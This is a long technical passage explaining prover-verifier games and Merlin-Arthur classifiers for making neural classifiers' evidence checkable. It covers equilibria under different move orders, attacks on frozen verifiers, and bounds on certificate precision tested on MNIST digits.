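The game is about a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The correct answer $y$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The prover sees the input $x$ and sends a certificate $z$. The verifier, which may also see some or all of the input, outputs $V(x,z)$, the probability it assigns to "yes". Each player minimises its own average loss:

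$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\bigl[-y\log V(x,z)-(1-y)\log\bigl(1-V(x,z)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad L_P=\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log V(x,z)\bigr].$$

The verifier's loss $L_V$ is the usual one for a classifier. The prover's loss $L_P$ is what the verifier's loss would be if every correct answer were "yes". On true cases ($y=1$) the two losses are identical, so the prover gains by sending evidence that the verifier can check. On false cases, lowering one loss raises the other. Suppose the verifier puts the probability of "yes" at 90%. If the correct answer is "yes", both losses are 0.15 bits. If it is "no", the verifier's loss is 3.32 bits and the prover's is still 0.15.

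The same network thus acts as a helper on some inputs and as an adversary on others. This avoids training separate provers, but it is awkward when there are many classes, because the prover argues for a randomly chosen class. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that this class is rarely the right one. With ten classes, nine out of ten certificates would support a wrong answer.

Anil and colleagues look for a protocol whose completeness and soundness error rates are both zero. The verifier should be too weak to find the answer alone but strong enough to check a proof of it.

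### Eight orders of play

A player commits by fixing its strategy, which for a neural network means fixing its weights. The players can commit at the same time or one after the other, and they may learn the instance (an input and its correct answer) before, between or after these moves. This gives eight versions of the game. The table shows how the equilibria of each version relate to reliable protocols, which are both complete and sound.

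| Order of events | Is every reliable protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a reliable protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood the zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
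| Instance, both players at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier sees the input before committing to a strategy. It can then commit to always answering "yes" or always answering "no", whichever is correct for that input. This strategy ignores the prover and makes no mistakes on that input, but it is useless for judging others. Ordinary training avoids this because one set of weights has to work for many inputs.

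### A prover that does best by sending noise

Anil and colleagues use a toy problem called the binary erasure channel to explain the other failures. The input is a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier must decide whether it is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can send either the true bit or a blank, but it cannot send the wrong bit, so the message "1" proves that the bit is 1. In a reliable protocol, the prover sends "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier says "yes" only when it receives "1".

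A prover that must commit first does not choose this protocol. The table compares the prover's average loss, in bits, under two strategies. The verifier's probabilities stay between 1% and 99% to keep the losses finite.

| | Prover reveals the bit | Prover always sends a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier adapts to the prover's strategy | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| Verifier has already committed to "yes" only for "1" | 3.33 | 6.64 |

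If the prover moves first, the verifier adapts, so the top row applies. A prover that reveals the bit gets a confident "yes" half the time, at almost no loss, and a confident "no" the other half, at a loss of 6.64 bits. If it sends only blanks, the verifier can do no better than 50% accuracy, and the prover loses 1 bit every time. The prover therefore sends blanks. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood the zone", after the disinformation strategy of spreading so much rubbish that people can no longer tell what is true.

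The shape of the prover's loss explains the result. A verifier that responds optimally is calibrated, so when it gives "yes" a 70% probability, the answer is "yes" 70% of the time. Its average probability of "yes" therefore equals the share of cases where the answer is "yes", whatever the prover sends. The prover can affect only how much the probability varies from case to case. Because $-\log V$ climbs steeply as $V$ approaches zero, this variation raises the prover's average loss. If the prover's reward were the probability of "yes" instead, it would do equally well whether it revealed or hid the bit.

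### An equilibrium in which nobody listens

If both players commit to their strategies at the same time, every reliable protocol is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The verifier already makes no mistakes. The prover already gets a "yes" in every true case, and no other strategy would get it one in a false case.

The converse fails because there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the players ignore each other. On the erasure channel, the prover could always send a blank and the verifier could always answer 50%. The prover then gains nothing by sending proofs, because the verifier ignores them, and the verifier gains nothing by checking for proofs, because none arrive. This resembles the interlocking of rationale networks.

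Economists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium. In an example from *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021), a sender gets one of two equally likely messages and can pass it on only through its choice of action. One action earns 4 points, another earns 3 and a third earns none, while the receiver earns $\zeta$ points for guessing the message correctly. Suppose the sender first learns to take the 4-point action every time. Its choice then carries no information about the message, so the receiver has no reason to pay attention to it, and the sender has no reason to start signalling. Together they earn $4+\zeta/2$ points on average. If the sender used the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for the other, they could average $3.5+\zeta$, which is higher when $\zeta$ is above 1.

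### Why the verifier should commit first

A verifier that commits first can start the protocol by itself, because the prover will adapt to the verifier's rule. In the second row of the erasure channel table, the verifier has committed to saying "yes" only to "1". The prover's loss is now 6.64 bits for blanks and 3.33 for revealing the bit, so it reveals the bit. The rewards are the same as before, and only the order of moves has changed.

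The general proof assumes that the verifier has at least one perfectly complete and sound strategy available. It then has two steps:

1. Suppose the verifier commits to a perfect strategy. The prover's best reply is to send a convincing proof in every true case, and nothing it sends in a false case makes any difference. The verifier's loss is zero.
2. Suppose instead that the verifier gives some weight to a flawed strategy. If the flaw is incompleteness, there is a true case in which no certificate fully convinces it. If the flaw is unsoundness, there is a false case in which the prover can find a certificate that misleads it. Either way, its loss is above zero.

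A verifier that anticipates the prover's reply therefore never chooses a flawed strategy, so every Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader is a reliable protocol. The converse is also true. The theorem holds whether the prover commits before or after seeing the instance.

Later work has kept this order of moves. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the theorem with looser assumptions about the losses, for a game in which language models write solutions to mathematics problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a game in which one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution.

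### How training reaches the protocol

A good equilibrium is of little use if training cannot find it. On the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues could work out what gradient descent does when the players learn simultaneously. Let $a$ be the probability that the prover sends "1" when the bit is 1, and $b$ the probability that it sends "0" when the bit is 0. Otherwise it sends a blank. The share of blanks that come from a 1 is

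$$\frac{1-a}{2-a-b},$$

and a verifier that keeps up with the prover assigns roughly this probability to "yes" when it receives a blank.

Suppose training starts at $a=b=0.5$, so that a blank gets a "yes" with probability 50%. When the bit is 1, sending "1" gets a "yes" more often than that, so $a$ rises. When the bit is 0, sending "0" reveals it, so the prover switches to blanks and $b$ falls. Once $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, only one blank in ten comes from a 1. The verifier is now less likely to answer "yes" to a blank, so the prover gains even more by sending "1" when the bit is 1. At $a=1$ every blank comes from a 0, and the verifier answers "yes" only to "1".

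Anil and colleagues proved that training reaches this point from any starting point where the prover uses every permitted message at least occasionally. The proof assumes suitable learning rates, with the verifier learning much faster than the prover, and a small penalty that keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain. In the cooperative rationale games, by contrast, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a fast verifier made things worse, because it picked up accidental patterns that the prover then reinforced. In the prover-verifier game, the prover has a reason to break such a pattern, since in false cases it gains by sending whatever the verifier has come to accept.

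A prover that moves first takes into account how the verifier will react, and gradient descent instead lowers both $a$ and $b$ until the prover sends only blanks. For a verifier that moves first, Anil and colleagues showed only local convergence, meaning that training finds the good equilibrium if it starts close enough.

### Freezing the verifier and attacking it

High accuracy during training can be misleading, because the verifier may rely on a "tell" instead of checking the proof. A tell is an accidental feature of the prover's messages that differs between true and false cases. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the trained verifier, so that it could not adapt, and attacked it in two ways. They continued to train the prover against it, and they also adjusted the prover's messages directly, input by input, to make the verifier as likely as possible to output "yes".

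For comparison, they trained other verifiers with a fully cooperative prover, whose reward always depended on the right answer. The first of their two tasks was the erasure channel, with 16 possible messages and small neural networks as players. The verifier soon learned that the message "0" meant a 0 and found the full protocol after about 400 training steps.

The second task, FindThePlus, requires a visual search. Each image is 10 by 10 pixels in two colours and contains exactly one plus sign, three pixels wide and three high. The answer depends on the plus sign's colour, and blue means "yes" in the paper's illustrations. The prover is a network that takes the whole image as input and sends a message of 32 numbers. The verifier converts the message into positions for four small windows on the image and applies a simple linear classifier to their contents. The verifier cannot search the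 image on its own, so it depends on the prover's message to locate the plus sign.

The table gives the soundness of the frozen verifiers, the share of false cases in which they said "no". Completeness was 1.0 throughout, which is easy to achieve here because both attacks push the verifier towards "yes".

| Task | Attack on the frozen verifier | Trained in the game | Trained with a cooperative prover |
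|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Prover trained further | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel | Messages optimised directly | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Prover trained further | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Messages optimised directly | 0.99 | 0.0 |

Anil and colleagues label these figures "precision" in some places and "specificity" in others, but only specificity fits. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, so a verifier that always answers "yes" would have a precision of about 0.5 on balanced data, not zero.

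The zeros mean that the attacks fooled the cooperatively trained verifiers in every false case. This happened on FindThePlus even though the verifier looks at the actual image. A cooperative prover can use where it places the windows as a code, for example by putting them beyond the edge of the image to signal "yes". Such a code would work like the full stop that meant a positive review, and an adversary could use it on any image.

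The verifiers trained in the game learned to look for the plus sign. When the image contained a blue one, the prover sent its location, and the plus sign appeared at a consistent place in one of the windows. When there was none, the prover pointed to the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it. A person can quickly check the patch that supports a "yes", but a "no" rests only on the prover's failure to find a convincing patch, so its reliability depends on how well the prover searched.

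The scores show what training can achieve rather than its typical results. On the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues continued training until the verifier passed the test. On FindThePlus, where the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, they reported its highest score in the best of four runs. They also used tricks that made training faster and more consistent, though they did not find them essential. For example, they trained the prover to classify the images before the game began, so that its first messages would relate to the answer and the verifier would be less likely to ignore them. Too much of this preparation made the results worse.

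### When no perfect protocol exists

The theorem about verifiers that commit first assumes a perfect protocol exists. Wäldchen and colleagues object that many classification problems, including those in their own experiments, have no such protocol once the certificate's size is limited. A small certificate may be typical of a class without being exclusive to it. Suppose the best patch the prover may send appears in 90% of the "yes" images and 10% of the "no" images. If the verifier accepts the patch, completeness and soundness are both 90%. If it rejects the patch, soundness rises to 100% but completeness drops to zero.

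The four film reviews from the discussion of rationales illustrate the effect on the equilibrium. Suppose the verifier must decide whether a review is positive and sees only the words that the prover selects. Every word of "The film was good" also occurs, in the same order, in "The film was not good". A prover with the negative review can leave out "not" and send exactly what an honest prover would send from the positive one, so the verifier cannot tell the two reviews apart, whatever strategy it commits to.

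If all four reviews are equally common, the verifier minimizes its loss by answering 50% when it sees "good" without "not" and classifying the other two reviews perfectly. It can classify those two because "not bad" occurs only in a positive review and it can reject "bad" on its own. Its average loss is then 0.5 bits. This is a verifier-leading equilibrium, but it is neither complete nor sound. The proof fails at its first step because the verifier has no zero-loss strategy to choose.

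Larger certificates do not always help. In this example, any selection of words from the positive review can also come from the negative one, so the verifier could tell them apart only if the certificate were guaranteed to be complete. A verifier given the whole review could classify it directly, and the certificate would no longer explain its decision.

### Small errors and rare cases

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, criticise the theorem for requiring zero soundness error, which limits the game, like any interactive proof, to problems in NP. They call a protocol valid if the verifier accepts every true input with a higher probability than any false one. Once errors are allowed, they argue, a protocol can be valid without being an equilibrium, or the reverse.

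The players minimise an average loss, but validity depends on the worst case. Suppose there are three inputs, and the verifier has time for only one of three checks, which it chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The prover's certificates make no difference in this example.

| Input | Share of cases | Correct answer | Check A | Check B | Check C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common true case | 60% | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
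| Rare true case | 20% | Yes | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| False case | 20% | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

If the verifier uses B and C half the time each, it accepts both true cases with probability 50% and never accepts the false one. This protocol is valid, and anyone who repeats it often enough can tell true from false almost with certainty. But its average loss is 0.8 bits. The lowest possible loss is 0.4 bits, which the verifier achieves at equilibrium by using A and B half the time each. It then always accepts the common true case, but it accepts the rare true case and the false case equally often, so no amount of repetition can distinguish those two.

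Hammond and Adam-Day use a game in which the verifier can also ask questions, and they restore the link between equilibria and valid protocols by penalising the worst case instead of the average. In an experiment with pairs of small graphs, the game with questions improved the verifier's accuracy at recognising isomorphic graphs, but the one-message game did not.

### Whether training finds the equilibrium

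The theorem describes an equilibrium, but people will use the networks that training produces, which may not reach it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that machine learning has used prover-verifier games mainly to train models. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and they settle for an approximate, local one.

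In their experiments, Anil and colleagues trained the two players in alternation and looked for a Nash equilibrium, rather than training the verifier-leading game that their theorem supports. A verifier that leads has to work out how the prover would respond to each change in its strategy, which often takes too much computation. Every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so their search can find a reliable protocol, but it can also end with a verifier that ignores the prover.

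Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method for training a leading verifier in which the prover learns much faster than the verifier, so the prover has nearly finished adapting before the verifier moves again. Under suitable conditions, this converges to a local equilibrium with the verifier in the lead. However, the method requires a correction to the verifier's updates that becomes impractical for large provers, and Hammond and Adam-Day did not use the more advanced methods in their experiments. Anil and colleagues did the reverse on the erasure channel, updating the verifier five times for every update of the prover.

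The attacks on the frozen verifier partly make up for this by testing directly whether a prover that adapts to the verifier can mislead it. But they reveal only the weaknesses that the optimiser finds. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may accept some false proofs that are hard to find. They also warn that a system may behave unexpectedly if developers deploy it before training reaches an equilibrium.

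## Merlin-Arthur classifiers and a measurable bound on informativeness

The theorem of Anil and colleagues applies only when a perfect protocol exists, and it describes an equilibrium that training may never reach. Wäldchen and colleagues require neither a perfect protocol nor an equilibrium. They train a classifier with one helpful and one hostile prover, measure its error rates on test data, and prove that low error rates imply informative certificates, as long as two assumptions hold. A first version of the work, *Formal Interpretability with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, appeared in 2022, and the final version in 2024.

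### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The verifier is called Arthur and the cooperative prover Merlin, as in Babai's protocols. A third player, Morgana, is an adversarial prover. Merlin selects a part of the input to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana selects a part to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur receives only the selected part, without knowing who sent it, and answers with a class or "don't know".

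Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the game with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky are equally common in both classes. If Merlin and Arthur collude by using sea for "boat" and sky for "island", Morgana can send the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Arthur can't tell the provers apart, so Merlin gets the same answer and can no longer use the code. Merlin has to send parts that occur in only one class, such as the boat itself.

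*Interactive Classification 2*, a blog post about the method, illustrates this requirement with a picture of a dog. Covering parts of the dog may make the classifier unsure, but it should not convince the classifier that the picture shows a cat.

Chang and colleagues used the same kind of adversary, but gave each class its own verifier and two provers. A single Arthur for all classes needs to learn basic shapes such as edges and corners only once, and can use the fact that every image belongs to exactly one class.

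The trick with the four film reviews, in which the prover sends "The … good" to signal "not good", also fails against Morgana. Every certificate in that code also occurs in a review of the opposite class. Morgana can therefore fool Arthur on all four reviews, so soundness is 0%.

For this to work, Arthur has to judge each certificate on its own. In a debate, another game with two opposing provers, the judge sees the evidence from both sides together. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which this allows collusion, and Arthur is always right even though the certificates are uninformative. Each input is a pair of numbers. Class −1 contains (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and class 1 contains (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and so on. Apart from the ends of the list, every number occurs once in each class, so a single number is not evidence of either class. Merlin always sends the smaller number,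 and Arthur picks the pair with the largest sum among those that fit everything it has received. For (3, 4), Merlin sends the 3, which fits both (3, 4) and (3, 2), and Arthur correctly picks (3, 4). Morgana can add only another 3 or the 4, and both fit (3, 4), so Arthur's answer doesn't change.

### Losses and the training loop

For an image $x$ of class $c(x)$, each prover chooses a mask $s$ that keeps at most $k$ pixels. The masked image $s\cdot x$ has a fixed or random value everywhere else. Arthur outputs a probability $A_l$ for each class $l$ and a probability $A_0$ for "don't know". There are two losses, one for masks from Merlin and one for masks from Morgana:

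$$L_M=-\log A(s\cdot x)_{c(x)},\qquad L_{\widehat M}=-\log\bigl(A(s\cdot x)_0+A(s\cdot x)_{c(x)}\bigr).$$

Suppose Arthur assigns 70% probability to the right class, 20% to "don't know" and 10% to a wrong class. The loss is 0.51 bits if Merlin chose the mask and 0.15 bits if Morgana did, because "don't know" counts as acceptable only when Morgana chose the mask.

Merlin looks for the mask that minimises $L_M$, and Morgana for the one that maximises $L_{\widehat M}$. Arthur minimises the average of

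$$(1-\gamma)\,L_M+\gamma\,L_{\widehat M},$$

where the weight $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0$, Arthur ignores Morgana's attacks and is free to collude with Merlin. At $\gamma=1$, it can reach a perfect score by answering "don't know" to everything. Wäldchen and colleagues chose values above 0.5 to make sure of good soundness.

Arthur first trains on whole images. Training then repeats the following steps:

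1. Merlin and Morgana each select a mask for every image in a batch.
2. Arthur adjusts its weights to lower its combined loss on the masked images.
3. If the provers are neural networks, Merlin's network adjusts its weights to lower $L_M$, and Morgana's adjusts its weights to raise $L_{\widehat M}$.
4. After a pass through the masked images, Arthur trains on the whole images again.

The third step of the pseudo-code in the 2024 paper lowers Morgana's loss. This looks like a misprint, since Morgana raises it in both the paper's text and the 2022 version.

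The provers can be networks or optimisers that search for the best mask separately for each image. Merlin's objective includes the true class, so an optimiser acting as Merlin needs the label of every image it masks. A network needs labels only during training and can then select pixels from unlabelled images.

### Why measure afterwards

The aim is for Merlin's certificates to have high precision. If $M(y)$ is the certificate that Merlin selects from input $y$, and $M(y)\subseteq x$ means that input $x$ contains it too, Merlin's average precision is

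$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Bigl[\Pr_{x}\bigl[c(x)=c(y)\mid M(y)\subseteq x\bigr]\Bigr].$$

For each input, we take its certificate, find all the inputs that contain it, and calculate what share of them belong to the same class as the original input. We then average this share over all inputs.

Computing a small, precise feature for each input directly would be simpler than using the game, but it is computationally hard. For a neural network, it means finding the smallest set of pixels that almost determines the output, whatever the other pixels are. If the network has two or more layers, even finding a set close to the smallest size is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also give fast methods for every problem in NP. Wäldchen and colleagues mention an algorithm that solves a relaxed version of the problem, but for images of a reasonable size it guarantees only features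 that cover the whole picture.

Even checking the precision of a given feature is difficult. In realistic data, a feature large enough to indicate the class usually occurs only once, so its precision can't be estimated by counting the examples that contain it. Some methods fill in the rest of the image artificially, but the result then depends on how they fill it in. For example, if a method keeps only a cat-shaped area of a black image and surrounds it with random noise, a cat appears that wasn't in the original. Conversely, a generator trained on photographs in which ships are always on water will add water around a ship, which can hide the fact that the classifier uses only the water.

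Wäldchen and colleagues handle this problem the way developers handle training ordinary classifiers, which is also hard in theory. Developers use a method that tends to work, then check the classifier's accuracy on test data. In the Merlin-Arthur game, completeness and soundness take the place of accuracy, so if training fails, the test results will show it. The bound applies to any snapshot from training, so the players do not need to be in equilibrium.

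### A guarantee for almost all of the data

The theorems cover two classes, −1 and 1, and assume that each input belongs to exactly one of them. Arthur fails on an input if it does not give the right class for Merlin's certificate, or if Morgana can get it to give the wrong one. Let $E$ be the set of inputs on which Arthur fails. For a given Merlin, define

$$\epsilon_M=\min_{A}\,\max_{\widehat M}\;\Pr\bigl[x\in E\bigr].$$

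The quantity $\epsilon_M$ is the failure rate of the best possible Arthur against the best possible Morgana. By the min-max theorem, there is a reduced dataset $D'$ that covers at least a share $1-\epsilon_M$ of the data and on which Merlin's certificates have a precision of 1.

For the proof, let $D'$ be the set of inputs on which the best Arthur does not fail. Suppose that $D'$ contains an input $y$ of class 1 and an input $x$ of class −1, and that Merlin's certificate from $y$ also occurs in $x$. Arthur does not fail on $y$, so it answers "class 1" when it receives this certificate. Morgana could then send the same certificate from $x$, and Arthur would wrongly answer "class 1". Arthur would therefore fail on $x$, which contradicts the assumption that $x$ is in $D'$.

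A guarantee for the whole dataset would be more useful. However, the average precision can be lower than $1-\epsilon_M$, because a few inputs outside $D'$ can contain the certificates of many inputs inside it.

### One fish or many fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues show this with 14 images that contain six different fish and six different fruits.

| | Class −1: "one fish or many fruit" | Class 1: "one fruit or many fish" |
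|---|---|---|
| Six images | One fish in each | One fruit in each |
| One image | All six fruits | All six fish |

Merlin sends a fish from class −1 and a fruit from class 1 whenever it can. Arthur answers "class −1" to any fish and "class 1" to any fruit. This works for the 12 images with a single object. It fails for the other two, because the image with six fruits contains no fish for Merlin to send, and any fruit from it makes Arthur answer "class 1". The failure rate is 2 in 14, or 1/7.

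Yet every certificate is uninformative. Each fish occurs in two images, once alone in class −1 and once with the other fish in class 1, so its precision is 0.5. The same is true of each fruit, with the classes reversed. If we remove the two crowded images, as the min-max theorem allows, each fish occurs only in class −1 and each fruit only in class 1, so their precision rises to 1.

More objects make the problem worse. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the failure rate is only 1%, and the precision is still 0.5.

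The game of Yu, Chang and colleagues, in which an adversary classifies the leftover part of the input, has the same weakness. When the prover removes the only fish from an image, the adversary has no information left to classify it with, so it can classify only the two crowded images.

### Asymmetric feature correlation

The code succeeds because the fish are spread over many images in one class and bunched in a single image in the other. Asymmetric feature correlation (AFC) measures this difference. Take any set of features $F$ and consider only the inputs that contain at least one of them, which form the set $F^*$. For a feature $z$ in $F$ and a class $l$, the ratio

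$$\kappa_l(z,F)=\frac{\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D_{-l}}[z\subseteq x\mid x\in F^*]}{\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D_{l}}[z\subseteq x\mid x\in F^*]}$$

compares how often the feature occurs among these inputs in the other class, $-l$, and in class $l$. Let $F$ be the six fish and $l$ be class −1. Only one image in class 1 contains any fish, and it contains all six, so the numerator is 1. Six images in class −1 contain a fish, and each fish is in one of them, so the denominator is 1/6. The ratio is 6.

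The AFC of the dataset is the worst case over both classes and all sets of features:

$$\kappa=\max_{l}\,\max_{F}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal D_l|_{F^*}}\Bigl[\max_{z\in F,\;z\subseteq y}\kappa_l(z,F)\Bigr].$$

The average is over the inputs of class $l$ that contain a feature from $F$, and each input contributes its highest ratio. For the fish and fruit, the AFC is 6.

The AFC can never exceed the largest number of features in a single input. *Interactive Classification 3*, another post in the same series, puts this ceiling at about $d^2$ for a text of $d$ words, where a feature is any run of consecutive words. If a feature can be any set of pixels, the ceiling grows exponentially with the number of pixels in the image. Even a 28-by-28-pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, so the ceiling is too high to be useful in practice.

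### How good Morgana has to be

The min-max theorem assumes that Morgana finds a misleading certificate whenever there is one. An exhaustive search can do this for small tables of data. For example, there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven fields from a record with 14. Such a search is infeasible for images.

The second theorem requires less of Morgana. It needs to find only certificates that Merlin also uses, and only about as often as Merlin finds them. The relative success rate is

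$$\alpha=\min_{l}\frac{\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D_{-l}}\bigl[A(\widehat M(x))=l\mid x\in F_l^*\bigr]}{\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D_{l}}\bigl[A(M(x))=l\mid x\in F_l^*\bigr]},$$

where $F_l^*$ contains every input with a certificate that Merlin uses to convince Arthur of class $l$. Suppose the classes are handwritten 2s and 4s. Among the 2s that contain one of Merlin's certificates for "2", Merlin succeeds with 90%. Some of the 4s contain such a certificate as well, and Morgana convinces Arthur that 45% of them are 2s. The ratio for this class is then 0.5.

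Wäldchen and colleagues also construct a dataset on which Morgana has almost no chance of fooling Arthur. Each image in class −1 has $k$ non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number, and a partner in class 1 that contains the same $k$ pixels and many more. Merlin sends all $k$ pixels from an image in class −1, and any $k+1$ non-zero pixels from an image in class 1. Arthur chooses class 1 if there are $k+1$ pixels, and class −1 if there are $k$ pixels whose values add up to the fixed number. With Merlin's help Arthur is always right, even though the pixels Merlin sends for class −1 are just as common in class 1. To fool Arthur on a class 1 image, Morgana would have to find $k$ pixels with the right sum, which is the NP-hard subset sum problem. Measured soundness could then look high only because Morgana's search fails.

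The researchers expect such extreme cases to be rare in real data. They argue that $\alpha$ should be large as long as Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's.

### The bound for the whole dataset

The second theorem gives a lower bound on Merlin's average precision over all of the data:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(M)\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+r\,\epsilon_s/B},\qquad\text{where } r=\frac{\kappa}{\alpha}.$$

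It has five ingredients:

- $\epsilon_c$ is the completeness error, the share of inputs for which Arthur does not give the right class with Merlin's help. It refers to whichever class has the higher share.
- $\epsilon_s$ is the soundness error, the share of inputs for which Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong class, again in the worse of the two classes.
- $\kappa$ is the AFC.
- $\alpha$ is Morgana's relative success rate.
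- $B$ is the class imbalance, the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller.

The formula comes from considering together all the certificates with which Merlin convinces Arthur of one class. Because completeness is high, most inputs of that class contain at least one of them. Few inputs of the other class do, since otherwise a Morgana as good as Merlin would find them and the soundness error would be high. As a group, the certificates are therefore strong evidence for one class. The AFC limits how much weaker a single certificate can be as evidence than the group. In the fish example, the six fish together cover six images in class −1 and one in class 1, a ratio of 6 to 1. A single fish covers one image in each class, a ratio of 1 to 1, which is lower by a factor of 6.

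Suppose the completeness error is 0.05, the soundness error is 0.02, and the other three quantities are 1. The bound is then

$$1-0.05-\frac{0.02}{0.95+0.02}\approx 0.93.$$

Subtracting the binary entropy of the precision from the class entropy converts this into bits. The class entropy is 1 bit if the classes are equally common. The table shows what happens when only the AFC changes.

| AFC | Average precision is at least | Mutual information is at least |
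|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.36 bits |
| 100 | 0.27 | No guarantee |

In the last row, the bound is true but useless, because certificates with a precision of 0.5 also satisfy it. A weak Morgana lowers the bound in the same way as a high AFC, since the formula contains only the ratio $\kappa/\alpha$. If Morgana succeeds one sixth as often as Merlin and the AFC is 1, the guaranteed precision is again 0.84. A lower soundness error can make up for either problem. With an AFC of 100, reducing it from 0.02 to 0.001 raises the bound from 0.27 to about 0.85.

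Unequal classes change the precision bound only a little here, but they have a larger effect on the mutual information bound. If one class is nine times as common as the other and the AFC is 6, the guaranteed precision is still about 0.83. However, always naming the larger class would be right 90% of the time, and the initial uncertainty about the class is only 0.47 bits. A precision of 0.83 therefore guarantees no mutual information.

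The bound also applies only to average precision, so some certificates may be much less precise. An average precision of 0.93 guarantees that about 65% of inputs have a certificate with a precision of at least 0.8.

In the fish-and-fruit example, both errors are 1/7 and the AFC is 6, which gives a bound of 0.36, below the true precision of 0.5. Leaving out the AFC by setting it to 1 would give 0.71, which is above the true precision and so not a valid lower bound. As the number of fish and fruits grows, the bound approaches 0.5, so no formula of this kind could give a much higher valid bound.

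The four film reviews illustrate the theorem in a case where no perfect protocol exists. From two of them, Merlin can send "not good" and "not bad", which are fully informative. From the other two, Merlin can send only words that also occur in the opposite class, and Arthur answers "don't know". Soundness is perfect and the completeness error is 0.5. The theorem guarantees an average precision of at least 0.5, and the actual value is 0.75.

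### What is measured and what is assumed

Anyone with labelled test data can estimate the two error rates and the class imbalance. The estimates need a margin, because test sets are finite. With $N$ test inputs per class, the true errors exceed the measured ones by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. For 1,000 inputs per class and 95% confidence, this is about 0.047. If we add it to both errors in the example, the guaranteed precision falls from 0.93 to 0.83 with an AFC of 1, and from 0.84 to 0.60 with an AFC of 6.

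Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), who play the same game with named concepts instead of pixels in *Neural Concept Verifier*, acknowledge that neither the AFC nor the relative success rate can in general be estimated from data. They still consider the theorem worthwhile because it replaces the question of whether the certificates are informative, which nobody can check, with two measurable error rates. But this is worthwhile only if the assumptions are plausible. For example, an auditor who reports errors of 0.05 and 0.02 has shown that precision is at least 0.93, 0.84 or 0.27, depending on the value of an unknown quantity.

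Wäldchen and colleagues assume that both quantities are moderate constants. They give two reasons why a high AFC may do little harm in practice. First, Merlin and Arthur would have to find the right set of features, which the researchers expect to be computationally hard. Second, the pair's code would have to work on new data. A pattern of pixels that happens to be bunched in the training images may not be bunched in the test images, and relying on it there would cause errors. *Interactive Classification 3* calls this analysis highly speculative and notes that nobody has verified it on real-world data.

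Even a perfect bound describes only the dataset in question. In one well-known collection of photographs, water is a strong sign of a boat, but elsewhere water often appears without boats. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for biased datasets like this, in which the guaranteed precision falls by the amount of the bias. A certificate that looks odd but passes the test can therefore be useful, because it shows where the dataset may be unrepresentative.

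### Tests on handwritten digits

To compare the bound with the actual precision, the researchers needed data simple enough for features to recur. They used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and trained Arthur to tell 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s. The provers could send 1 to 64 pixels. One certificate from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 appeared in 16 images, all of them 2s.

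The tests compared three versions of the game:

- **Optimisers:** Merlin and Morgana both search for the best mask for each image separately, in 200 steps.
- **Mixed:** Merlin is a neural network that learns to produce masks, and Morgana is an optimiser.
- **Networks:** both provers are neural networks.

In every version, the bound stayed below the measured precision. The two were close for large masks, but the bound dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop recognising one class when given only a few pixels, while still recognising the other. The bound uses the error for the worse class. If Arthur recognises every 2 but only 10% of the 4s, for example, the completeness error is 0.9 and the guaranteed precision can't exceed 0.1, however good the certificates for 2s are.

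The bound was tightest when both provers used the same method. It was too pessimistic in the mixed version, because Merlin had to rely on general rules learned from the training images, while Morgana could tailor its attack to each test image. This imbalance raises the measured errors without making Merlin's certificates any less informative. The mixed version does help in training, because an optimiser in Morgana's role can find a new weakness in Arthur at once, whereas a network tends to break down when Arthur is hard to fool and then takes a while to find new weaknesses.

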